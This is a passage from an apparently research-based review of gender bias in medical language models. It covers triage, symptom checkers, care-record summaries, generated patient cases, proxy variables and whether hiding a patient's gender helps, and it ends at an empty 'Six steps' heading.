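*Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2025) found differences in the opposite direction from DeepSeek's. The researchers used a small public sample of the same Boston records and made 12 versions of each case, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups. Three of the seven models rated women and men differently. The table shows the average level those three assigned, where a lower number is more urgent.

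| Model and prompt | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, standard | 2.76 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, standard | 2.59 | 2.44 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, step by step | 2.89 | 2.81 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, standard | 2.95 | 2.68 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, step by step | 3.09 | 3.07 |

Wherever the difference was statistically significant, the models rated women as more urgent. Claude 3 Sonnet's gap of 0.27 levels is large compared with DeepSeek's in EQUITRIAGE, where the net gap of 4.4 points amounts to only about 0.04 levels if most flips were by one level. Lee and colleagues note that rating women as more urgent contradicts the usual disparities in health care. They suspect that it comes from the later stages of training, in which developers try to make models behave well, but they didn't test this.

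The other four models (Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and o3-mini) showed no significant difference between women and men. These results are evidence against a gender gap in those models, although equal averages can hide many individual changes in advice that cancel out, and a small sample can miss a small gap. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, describes gender bias as particularly common in medical language models. That can be true even if women are at no consistent disadvantage, because a difference in either direction counts as bias.

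Lee and colleagues also found that step-by-step prompts removed the sex difference in GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Sonnet and roughly halved it in Claude 3 Haiku. The model o3-mini, trained to reason before answering, showed no significant bias by sex or race.

This conflicts with EQUITRIAGE, where step-by-step reasoning nearly doubled DeepSeek's net gap. The two teams tested different models with different prompts, so both results could be right. Neither result shows that reasoning reduces or increases bias in general. Young and Matthews also didn't test models like o3-mini that reason without being asked, as many newer models do, so their warning applies to asking an ordinary model to reason.

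The studies agree more on accuracy than they seem to. When Lee and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning on Boston cases, agreement with the nurses fell from 0.56 to 0.39. On Korean cases, where three experts had corrected the triage levels in hindsight, agreement stayed at 0.60. Some of the drop in EQUITRIAGE may therefore reflect quirks in the Boston nurses' ratings, though these could hardly explain a model that sends nearly everyone to resuscitation.

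### Symptom checkers

Many people consult a symptom checker instead of a general chatbot. In *Sex-based diagnostic bias in AI symptom checkers*, Khan and Paasche-Orlow (2026) tested the symptom checkers Ada Health, Isabel Healthcare and Docus AI in March 2026. They entered four cases for "John" and "Jane", both in their forties. The cases were a heart problem with chest pressure, a heart problem without it, a blood clot in the lung and a panic attack.

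All three products gave different answers for John and Jane in at least some cases. When both had chest pressure, Isabel ranked a heart attack first for John and third for Jane. When neither did, the ranks were reversed. Without chest pressure, Ada estimated a 6% chance of a heart attack for John and 3% for Jane. In the lung clot case, Docus ranked the right diagnosis second for John and first for Jane.

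Docus also gave contradictory explanations. When the symptoms did not include chest pressure, it rated the probability of a heart problem as high for John, explaining that such symptoms occur "especially in males", but only moderate for Jane, explaining that they occur "especially in women". It called immediate medical attention "crucial" for John but only recommended that Jane seek a prompt evaluation. The explanations evidently did not show how Docus had arrived at its ratings.

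The condition that the case described got a lower rank or probability for Jane than for John in five of the 12 comparisons, a higher rank or probability in two, and the same in five. Twelve comparisons are too few to establish a pattern. Khan and Paasche-Orlow also ran each case only once, so they can't separate the effect of sex from ordinary variation between sessions, and they always tested John first. They present the results as a reason for larger studies, and the evidence supports little more than that.

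Tests on real patients don't rely on invented cases, but they can't compare pairs of cases that differ only in sex. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* used 100 heart attack cases, 76 of them in men. On average, the checkers listed heart attack first for 48.7% of the men and 45.8% of the women, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They listed it in their top five for 82.1% of the men and 67.2% of the women, a statistically significant difference. But the women may have had different symptoms from the men, so this gap doesn't show that the checkers responded to sex itself.

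### Consumer chatbots and forced choices

In January 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health chatbot. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reported that the chatbot undertriaged 51.6% of emergencies. The researchers gave it each case in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, any barriers to care, and whether the text included an anchoring remark (one that could pull the answer in a particular direction).

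In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) objected that the prompt resembled an exam, since it made the chatbot choose one of four letters, answer only from the information given and ask no questions. They could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested five general models. The clearest result came from a severe asthma case, which they ran 25 times in each format. The table shows how often each model recommended emergency care.

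| Model | Choosing a letter | Answering in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

This is strong evidence that the format can create apparent undertriage, but asthma was an extreme case. Across all 17 cases, messages worded as a patient might write them raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%. The team also used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to judge the written answers, although both were among the models being tested. Nobody repeated the experiment on ChatGPT Health itself, so the 51.6% could still be right for that product in that format.

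Fraile Navarro and colleagues also reran all 16 versions of two of the original emergencies, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, so changing the patient's gender made no difference. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in only 7 of 16 asthma versions and 9 of 16 diabetes versions. Its answers varied mostly when the text contained an anchoring remark, which suggests that gender wasn't the main cause.

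The criticism matters for gender-swap tests because EQUITRIAGE, Wong's study and Omar and colleagues' study all made models choose from a short list. A model that is nearly undecided between two levels of urgency may switch because of a tiny change, which is then recorded as a difference of a whole level. This may have happened in Wong's study, where the "doctor's appointment" for young women was often an urgent one. A forced choice can also hide a gap. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the asthma case wrong in all 25 letter-choice runs, and if it did so for both sexes, a gender-swap test would give it a perfect flip rate of zero.

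Free-text answers are closer to what patients see, but their urgency has to be graded consistently, ideally by clinicians who don't know which version they are reading. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* (2026) describes a study in which people using chatbots often left out important information, and small changes in wording frequently led to very different advice. A gender-swap test holds the wording fixed, so it would miss any disadvantage caused by women and men describing the same illness differently.

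## Gender bias in summaries, assumed patient sex and generated cases

Language models also summarize long records and invent cases for teaching, neither of which determines a patient's care by itself. A summary has to leave out most of the facts in a long record, and a model may leave out different facts for women and men. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, still expected summaries to be less prone to bias than diagnoses or treatment advice, which seems reasonable because the facts are already in the record.

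### Summaries of care records in London

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used notes from a London local authority in which social workers described older people's care needs. Llama 3, Meta's language model, rewrote each note with the person's gender reversed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman excluded notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, and dropped pairs whose sentences no longer matched. That left notes on 617 people with an average age of 82.

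Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models, BART and T5, date from 2019, and the other two, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, came out in 2024. Rickman compared the summaries' tone, how often they used words on certain themes, and how often they used each word.

Tone was the least useful measure. Rickman had to drop one of three tone-scoring programs because it gave the original notes different scores when only the gender changed, and the scores from the other two barely agreed. Both gave Gemma's summaries of women slightly more positive scores than its summaries of men, but a summary of care needs can sound positive simply because it leaves out illnesses.

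The counts of words by theme are easier to interpret.

| Theme | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma used 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8% more about mental health. Llama 3 summarised the same notes with no significant gender difference on any measure, so summarising does not inevitably produce a gap. Llama 3 is an imperfect comparison because it also wrote the gender-swapped notes. But if it had toned down the female versions, its summaries would probably have shown a gap too.

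The statistical tests on these themes overstate the certainty of the result because they treat every word as separate evidence, although related words tend to appear together in the same summary. But Rickman found the same pattern in about 400 invented notes, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Gemma described men and women differently. It used "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times for men and 276 for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair of summaries, the man had "a complex medical history" and the woman was "living alone in a town house". In another, the man had been treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications". Gemma also described women more often as coping "despite" their problems.

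Gemma also used "able" more often for men and "needs" more often for women, which doesn't fit the idea that it simply made women sound healthier. The more consistent difference is that it described women more vaguely. Their summaries often began by describing the document ("The text describes…"), while men's began with the person.

The gap came mostly from Gemma leaving out women's conditions rather than inventing conditions for men. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, in which a summary used a term that was not in the note.

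### From a summary's wording to a person's care

Rickman did not observe any care decisions. For Gemma's wording to reduce a woman's care, somebody would have to rely on the summary, underestimate her needs because of it, and not correct that impression later. Rickman suggests in a March 2025 working paper that summaries will be most useful to people who don't know the case, such as managers allocating cases and workers taking over new ones. These readers are the least likely to notice omissions. Visiting the person should correct some false impressions, but a mildly worded summary might also delay the visit.

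In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), many of the health professionals who tried AI summaries read the summary first and then checked particular graphs to confirm it. This habit is good at catching false statements but worse at catching omissions, because a summary that doesn't mention delirium gives the reader no reason to look for it.

There is also experimental evidence that wording can affect treatment. *Do Words Matter?* randomly gave 413 medical students and junior doctors either a neutral or a stigmatising note about the same hypothetical man with sickle cell disease. According to HCPLive's *stigmatizing language in medical records affects future treatment*, the junior doctors who read the stigmatising note chose less intensive pain treatment, averaging 4.7 on a scale from 2 to 7, compared with 5.3 for the neutral note. Gemma's vagueness is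 much milder than stigmatising language, so its effect could be smaller.

A direct test would give care managers Gemma's male and female summaries of the same note and ask how many hours of help the person needs. The researchers should first edit the summaries so both describe a woman. Otherwise, they couldn't separate the effect of Gemma's wording from the managers' own assumptions about women and men.

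Summaries can also affect later models. If a summary omits a woman's delirium and replaces the full note in her record, the delirium will be missing from the data, much as an illness is when nobody orders the test for it.

Patients sometimes read a model's answers with no professional in between. In a master's thesis at MIT, *Evaluating Differences in GPT-4 Treatment by Gender in Healthcare Applications*, Pan (2025) had people assess GPT-4's answers to medical questions, including gender-swapped versions. Answers for women more often recommended supportive resources, while answers for men more often advised emergency care. But this difference followed the gender of the original patient, so it could come partly from what women and men asked about. Pan also found that language models did not reliably match human assessors in judging errors and urgency, which is a reason not to have another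 model grade such answers.

### Guessing a patient's sex

A model may also assume a patient's sex when the text doesn't state it. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, tested this with 50 cases from 44 specialties, written so that the patient's sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. They first left the sex out and made four models choose "male" or "female", then repeated the test but let the models abstain. Finally, they stated the sex and asked for the five most likely diagnoses. The table gives the results at a medium setting for randomness, with ten runs per case.

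| Model | Guessed "female" when forced to choose | Abstained when allowed | Male and female lists with at least one different diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 100% | 78% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 58% | 58% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59% | 84% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37% | 80% | 58% |

Tsintsiper and colleagues compared the forced guesses with an even split. That is the wrong standard for some cases, because a case can suggest the same diagnosis in either sex and still be more likely to describe one than the other. For example, swollen finger joints may point to rheumatoid arthritis in either sex, but most people with rheumatoid arthritis are women.

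All four models always guessed "female" in psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology, and "male" in cardiology and urology. The team argues that real disease rates can't explain this, since depression and anxiety are only about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women. But at those odds, always guessing "female" would give the most correct answers. Most specialties also had only one or two cases, so a figure of 100% may just mean that a model repeated one answer. The guesses show which sex a model associates with a specialty, but not how strongly.

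Letting the models abstain removed most of the guesses. Gemini's lean towards men disappeared, with 10% of its answers "female" and 10% "male", and DeepSeek's lean towards women nearly disappeared. Claude still answered "female" three times as often as "male". Developers can therefore avoid many such guesses by allowing "not stated" as an answer instead of requiring a sex.

### Diagnosis lists for women and men

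Chance probably accounts for much of the seemingly large difference between the male and female diagnosis lists. The researchers did not report how much two lists for the same sex differed, but when they raised the randomness setting from its lowest to its highest level, the share of GPT-4o-mini's lists with a different diagnosis rose from 62% to 90% for the same patients. Even at the medium setting, a model's two lists shared about four of their five diagnoses on average. The researchers also did not report whether women's lists were less accurate than men's.

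Zack and colleagues provide a better estimate for GPT-4, because they ran 19 teaching cases through it 25 times for each combination of gender and race and tested whether the differences exceeded the variation between runs. Gender significantly changed the rank of the correct diagnosis in four cases. In a case of a blood clot in the lung, GPT-4 ranked the clot first for both women and men but ranked panic disorder higher for women. GPT-4 did not perform consistently worse for any group across all the cases.

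Some developers give the model itself a gender, for instance by telling it to act as a female doctor. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, gave six models 117 diagnostic puzzles and told each model that it was female, male or of no stated gender. For every model, the accuracy of the diagnosis stayed the same across the three versions in more than 90% of cases. (This counts two different wrong answers as the same, which flatters weaker models.)

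The models were less consistent about whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in all three roles in over 90% of cases, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in only 59%. Llama labelled the patient's gender relevant more often in the male role. In some specialties, models labelled gender "necessary" more often than "relevant", although anything necessary must also be relevant, so their answers to this question may be unreliable in any role.

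### Patients that models invent

Teachers can use language models to write practice cases, and developers can use them to produce artificial patient records. Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to describe 1,000 patients with each of 18 conditions and compared them with real American patients. As with rheumatoid arthritis, GPT-4 exaggerated known sex differences in other diseases. For example, women made up 96% of its multiple sclerosis patients. For conditions about equally common in both sexes, such as colon cancer, it described men more often.

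*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which wrote 36,000 cases in total. For each condition, the researchers subtracted the real percentage of patients who are women from the percentage in the generated cases. The median difference was −27 percentage points for o3-mini and −23 for DeepSeek-R1, so women were usually underrepresented.

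Both o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 exaggerated the share of whichever gender had the disease more often, so women weren't always the ones underrepresented. The percentage of women was off by more than 20 points for 10 of the 18 conditions with o3-mini and 12 with DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4 had also been off by that much for 12, so reasoning brought no clear improvement. In a sample of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, the stated basis for choosing a patient was that the disease was "more prevalent in" some group, with no actual rates used.

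Older open models had the same problem. In *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, two versions of Llama 2 got the gender mix wrong for 18 of 20 diseases. The exceptions were prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia (a complication of pregnancy), which each affect only one sex.

Simple instructions did not fix the bias in GPT-4's generated cases. Asking it to consider how common the disease was in each group made little difference, and asking it to avoid bias produced too many women and Black patients for every disease.

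### Real prevalence as a benchmark

A skew towards one gender is evidence of a stereotype only if it is larger than the skew among real patients. If two thirds of patients with a disease are women, a model that makes two thirds of its invented patients women matches the real proportion.

Even then, the model may not be wrong about the rates. Someone asked for a single example of rheumatoid arthritis might sensibly describe a woman, and a thousand people asked separately might all do the same. Docking and colleagues accept that models may be describing a typical patient rather than a representative one. Asking for 100 patients at once, or for the percentage who are women, would help show whether the model is doing this or has the rates wrong. Either way, if a teacher collects cases one at a time, students will see almost no men with the disease.

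The benchmark itself can also be wrong, since many prevalence figures count only people whom doctors have diagnosed. With c again standing for the share of a group's true cases that doctors diagnose:

recorded ratio of women to men = true ratio × (c for women / c for men)

Suppose a disease is equally common in women and men, but doctors diagnose 50% of women's cases and 80% of men's. Women will then make up 38% of recorded patients. Judged against those records, a model that generates 38% of its cases as women will look accurate even though it repeats the missed diagnoses, while a model that generates equal numbers of women and men will seem to overrepresent women by 12 percentage points.

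The same formula shows when missed diagnoses can't explain a gap. GPT-4's ratio of women to men with rheumatoid arthritis was 32 to 1, while the recorded ratio is 2 to 1. For GPT-4's ratio to be correct, doctors would have to be about 16 times as likely to diagnose a man's case as a woman's, which isn't credible. Prevalence figures can therefore reveal large exaggerations, but they can't settle differences of a few percentage points.

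A real difference in disease prevalence can also justify different diagnosis lists for women and men with the same symptoms. If GPT-4 used prevalence sensibly, it should have ranked the correct disease higher for the groups where it is more common. Zack and colleagues found that it did not do this consistently.

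## Indirect signals in the prompt, and whether hiding gender helps

If changing one word can change a model's advice, deleting that word may not solve the problem, because a record can reveal a patient's gender in many other places. The 2019 cost algorithm similarly disadvantaged Black patients without using race as an input. Deleting gender can also remove information a doctor would need.

### What remains after the word is gone

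Some proxy features are easy to spot, such as a first name, a past hysterectomy, or tamsulosin, a drug for an enlarged prostate. In French, even a job title can reveal gender, since "infirmière" means a female nurse. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) had to write job titles in both masculine and feminine forms and turn the rest of each patient's social history into a list of facts.

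Other signals are spread thinly through the text. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) used letters for applicants to a medical residency and replaced every name and pronoun with a female one. Models still identified the applicant's gender 63% of the time. When the researchers also removed the most revealing words, accuracy fell only to 60%. These letters describe doctors rather than patients, and 63% is modest accuracy, but the small drop suggests that no short list of banned words would hide gender completely.

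A little notation separates what hiding gender can fix from what it can't. Let f(x, g) be the urgency a model assigns to a note x with stated gender g, and let X be the notes that real patients have. The average gap between women (w) and men (m) then has two parts:

E[f(X, w) | w] − E[f(X, m) | m] = E[f(X, w) − f(X, m) | w] + (E[f(X, m) | w] − E[f(X, m) | m])

The first part is the effect of the gender word on women's notes. A gender-swap test measures this effect, and hiding gender removes it. The second part comes from differences between women's and men's notes, and it remains when gender is hidden. These differences include real differences in illness, but also differences in how patients write and how clinicians describe them.

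Hiding the name, age and gender in EQUITRIAGE removed the first part by design, so that result gives no information about the second.

### How much weight a field deserves

A proxy feature may predict illness, so a model that uses one isn't necessarily making a mistake. In *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*, Wu and Xiao (2026) built a test in which they knew exactly how predictive each field was.

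The researchers simulated patients with 6, 12 or 18 numeric fields and assigned each patient to one of two groups, which they hid from the model. Two thirds of the fields always affected a patient's true risk. The rest were proxies, whose values tended to differ between the groups, and the researchers controlled whether these also affected risk. They gave the model two patients and had it choose which to prioritise. In the main version, they also gave it 80 example patients with their risk scores.

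The researchers then replaced one patient's proxy values with those she would have had in the other group, and left everything else alone. They measured:

reliance = P(model chooses her | proxies as in group 1) − P(model chooses her | proxies as in group 0)

For comparison, they fitted a Bayesian linear regression, a standard statistical method, to the same 80 examples. The regression's reliance shows roughly how much weight those examples justified.

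When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's average reliance on them was zero, but every language model used them. The table gives reliance in percentage points for 12 fields. The last two columns come from a separate test that divided each proxy into four bands, labeled either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes.

| Model | Plain numbers | Ordered levels | Arbitrary codes |
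|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21 | 8.6 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24 | 10.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25 | 26.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

All four models relied more on ordered levels than on codes that carried the same information, although DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance. The models apparently treated a higher number as a sign of greater need, whether or not the examples supported that.

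Wu and Xiao next made the proxies informative, in steps, until they explained about a third of the variation in risk. The regression's reliance on them rose from zero to 23 points. The language models' reliance hardly changed, rising by an average of 0.05 points across three models for each point that the regression's rose. In a repeated measurement, the figure for GPT-5.6 Terra was 0.28, still far below the 1 point that would match the regression.

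DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the proxies were useless, which is almost entirely unjustified, and 21 points when the regression's was 23, which is about right. An audit that recorded only how often the answer changed would not show this difference.

Gender-swap tests have this problem too. Suppose a model orders a heart test 20 percentage points less often for the female version of a case. The difference may be sound inference if women with that record have far fewer heart attacks than men with the same record, but it is discrimination if they have just as many. A model that never changes its answer passes the gender-swap test either way, even though it ignores useful information if women's risk is lower.

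Accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. In one condition, reliance differed by 17 points between models while accuracy differed by about two.

The simulation gave the regression an advantage, because the researchers supplied it with the right type of formula and the right amount of noise. The proxies also had names that sounded like biomarkers, so it might have been reasonable for a model to rely on them. Renaming them as neighbourhood and job characteristics reduced reliance by 7 to 21 points when there were no examples, partly because a higher "community health index" suggests less need. But eighty examples should have been enough to correct a wrong assumption about the proxies, as they were for the regression.

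The only test on real records concerned race, not gender. Wu and Xiao asked Sonnet which of two discharged patients to call first. They changed only the higher-risk patient's record, replacing the insurer and admission source with values typical of the other racial group. Sonnet's average choice moved by only 0.2 points. When they changed the insurer from Blue Cross to Medicaid, under a rule that made Medicaid patients riskier, Sonnet's choices moved by 40.3 points, although the rule justified a shift of only 10.4. So models may ignore some real proxies and overreact to others.

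A hospital using this method would face the proxy-label problem again. The simulation's examples were labeled with true risk scores plus some random noise, but a hospital's would be labeled with recorded diagnoses. If those diagnoses missed more heart disease in women than in men, the regression would make a model's bias against women appear justified by the evidence.

### Tone, typos and advice to stay at home

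The way a patient writes can also influence the advice she gets. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues took 61 messages from cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, after removing cases where gender mattered medically. They edited each in nine ways. Two edits swapped or removed the patient's gender. Two made the patient sound unsure ("I think", "maybe") or dramatic ("Oh god"), because earlier research had associated both styles with women. The other five added exclamation marks, typos or stray spaces, or put everything in upper or lower case.

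Four models, including GPT-4, answered each version several times. The researchers also reran the unedited messages and subtracted the changes that occurred by chance. The table shows the remaining changes in percentage points, averaged over the models.

| Edit | Advice on managing at home changed | Newly told to manage at home | Newly and wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
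| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Dramatic wording changed more answers than swapping gender did. Putting the text in lower case changed nearly as many as the gender swap, so most of the 7.8 points may reflect sensitivity to edits in general rather than to gender. Comparing a gender swap with an equally small but meaningless edit would be a stricter test than comparing it with a rerun of the same text.

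The last two columns count only changes towards less care. The paper found no change in overall accuracy on these messages, so the edits must have corrected about as many answers as they spoiled. The authors describe the results as evidence of brittleness, not of a consistent shift in one direction.

Women fared worse than men after most edits. With extra spaces, for example, errors were about 7% more common for female patients. But these results compare different people with different complaints. If more of the women's messages were borderline cases, the advice they received would change more often even if the models ignored gender.

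The researchers also asked each model to guess the patient's gender after it had been removed. The best model was right only 55% of the time, so the edit hid gender fairly well. Yet the models' advice still differed between patients they guessed were women and those they guessed were men. Gourabathina and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's perception of gender affects its advice. The illness could also have influenced both the guess and the advice. GPT-4 gave no urgent advice to the cancer patients it guessed were women, which might only mean that it associates severe cases with men.

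In a follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina and colleagues found that swapping or removing gender lowered physicians' accuracy by at most 2.4 points on any of three decisions. Some models were about as steady, with average drops of 2.2 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 3.3 for MedGemma-27B and 3.4 for GPT-4o. Others were much worse, with drops of 10.4 for Qwen2.5-32B and 15.0 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The study also found that edits tended to increase unnecessary care, whereas the 2025 paper emphasised lost care. The two used different models and questions, so the direction of the harm probably depends on the set-up.

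These edits imitate a writing style, whereas Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real writing. They took about 8,000 conversations between chatbots and people of known gender and ethnicity, and added the same medical question to the end of each. Two open models then answered yes or no on whether the user should seek care. Their answers often differed between women and men, but the paper reports no consistent tendency to recommend care more or less often to women. Qwen3 did recommend care less often to non-binary users. Kearney and colleagues chose the questions the models were least sure about, which makes differences easier to find. Some users may also have stated their gender outright.

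A prompt's style may affect the quality of an answer as well as its conclusion. Outside medicine, *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that prompts with hedges, tag questions and other features associated with women's writing got simpler and less formal replies.

### A clinician's doubts in the notes

Clinicians' wording can influence a model in the same way. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, wrote neutral notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia (a chronic pain condition). They then replaced up to 21 phrases with versions that expressed doubt, blame or contempt. For example, "still has 10/10 pain" became "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10.'" Vital signs and test results stayed the same.

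All nine models tested recommended less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single stigmatising sentence was enough to shift decisions, and more sentences shifted them further. Expressions of doubt had the largest effect on treatment. Fibromyalgia patients had the largest reductions in recommended care, possibly because no blood test or scan can confirm their pain.

The patient's stated gender, race, age and name had far smaller effects. This is some evidence against a large direct gender bias in these models, but the comparison is uneven because it matches up to 21 altered phrases against a change in one characteristic.

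Some of the rewording changed the information in the note. "Frequently overuses oxycodone" describes different behaviour from "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", and a careful doctor might respond to the difference. The scoring also treated the most intensive option as the best, without a reference standard. But the effect of wording that casts doubt on the patient is harder to excuse, because a word like "insisting" doesn't change the patient's illness.

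Huang and colleagues did not test whether women's notes contain more doubting phrases. If they do, a gap in scores can arise without any mention of gender. Suppose these phrases lower a treatment score by 20 points and appear in 30% of women's notes and 15% of men's. Women's average score would then be 3 points lower than men's. A gender-swap test would miss this gap, and hiding gender would not remove it, because both leave the phrases in place.

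Asking a model to rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding helped less than having it reason for longer, and neither removed the effect. The models seem to have trouble identifying the language that influences them.

### Ten open models told to ignore social details

Telling a model to ignore information is not a reliable substitute for removing it. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 352 children's emergency visits. They added one line at a time about details such as race, language, insurance or housing, and told the models to ignore such details. They did not vary gender.

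The researchers first ran the unaltered cases five times and excluded one model because it rarely gave the same answer. Among the rest, neither size nor medical training guaranteed stability. A small Qwen model that the researchers had fine-tuned for triage changed its urgency level least, in 5.3% of comparisons, while the original version of that model changed it in 16.0% and the much larger GPT-OSS-120B in 40.8%.

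These rates overstate bias, because any extra line in the prompt can change an answer. In the original Qwen model, adding "White" changed 15.9% of answers and adding "Non-Hispanic Black" changed 19.0%, so adding a line probably mattered more than which race it named. A better measure compares two values of the same attribute directly. Noting that the family spoke English moved a net 9.4% of cases to a less urgent level, while noting that they needed an interpreter moved a net 8.2% to a more urgent one, a difference of nearly 18 points in favour of the families who needed interpreters.

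Aljohani and colleagues also checked that the fine-tuned model wasn't ignoring everything they added to the notes. When they added that a child was having a seizure, the model rated every case as more urgent. But they had trained it on nurses' decisions, so it could still have learned biases from the way nurses write about patients, as the model in Bordeaux may have done. An audit that only adds lines to a note would not detect those biases.

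An exploratory preprint suggests that bias can also enter through details that correlate with race. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 220 emergency records with 32 added details. The model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of urgency, and White patients came by ambulance more often than Black patients with the same triage level. But some of the added details, such as fear of a violent partner, were medically relevant, so the results are better used to guide further research than to estimate bias.

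### When hiding gender helps and when it harms

*From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) suggests that removing a patient's sex from the prompt is reasonable in triage, where sex should not affect priority, but may be unsafe in diagnosis and treatment. Two cases suggest that removing it may also be unsafe in some triage decisions.

In the first case, a 62-year-old has had crushing chest pressure for an hour, is sweating, and has low oxygen. These facts call for urgent care whatever the patient's gender. DeepSeek-V3.1 might still rate the patient as less urgent if she is described as a woman, as it usually did in EQUITRIAGE when a gender swap changed its answer on chest pain. If the prompt has no gender word or other clue to gender, the man and the woman get the same urgency level apart from noise, and no information needed for the rating is lost. That shared level could still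 be wrong, because hiding gender only removes the difference between the two answers.

In the second, a 26-year-old has pain low in the abdomen and feels faint, but has normal vital signs. The triage rules in Zhang's prompt put a possible ectopic pregnancy at level 2. They put a stable patient who needs several tests at level 3. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of women with these symptoms have an ectopic pregnancy, that half the patients are women, and that the hospital treats a risk above 2% as high:

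| | Risk with sex known | Risk with sex hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 3%, level 2 | 1.5%, level 3 |
| Man | 0%, level 3 | 1.5%, level 3 |

Hiding sex treats the two patients identically and delays care for the one who may be bleeding internally. Lowering the threshold would avoid that delay, but it would also send every man with the same pain to the front of the queue.

Most gender-swap studies can't measure this harm because they leave out such cases. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina et al.) removed any case containing words such as "pregnant", "ovary", "prostate" or "menopause". That is sensible for detecting unjustified changes, but it means the evidence that models lose little accuracy without gender comes from cases chosen because gender shouldn't matter in them.

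*Calibrated?* (2026) argues that removing identity markers is not enough, because the markers can be clinically relevant, models can infer them anyway, and a safe model should cope with harmless variation in its input. The first two points are strong. The third is a good goal for developers, but a hospital whose model doesn't yet meet that goal still has to decide what to put in the prompt.

Giving the model the medical fact that gender stands in for is better than hiding or showing gender everywhere. For the patient with abdominal pain, that fact is whether the patient could be pregnant. A transgender man whose record lists his gender as "male" might also need a pregnancy test, and the word "male" alone would hide that need. Likewise, a laboratory can use sex to estimate kidney function from creatinine and pass on only the estimate.

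The drawback is that "could be pregnant" also reveals that the patient is probably a woman. A hospital could limit this by including the field only for complaints where it changes the decision, and leaving it out for a sprained wrist. It should also keep gender in its records even when the model never receives it, so that people can check how women and men fared.

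## How to audit a language model against patients' health

A hospital that records gender can check whether women and men who got the same advice later fared equally well. The 2019 study used this kind of comparison, called an outcome test, to audit a risk score. Researchers have rarely run outcome tests on language models in use. Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications*, reviewed 38 studies available by January 2025 and found none that directly assessed bias after deployment. An outcome test requires a record of the model's advice and a measure of health that doesn't simply repeat clinicians' decisions, but it doesn't require access to the model's training data.

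### Six steps

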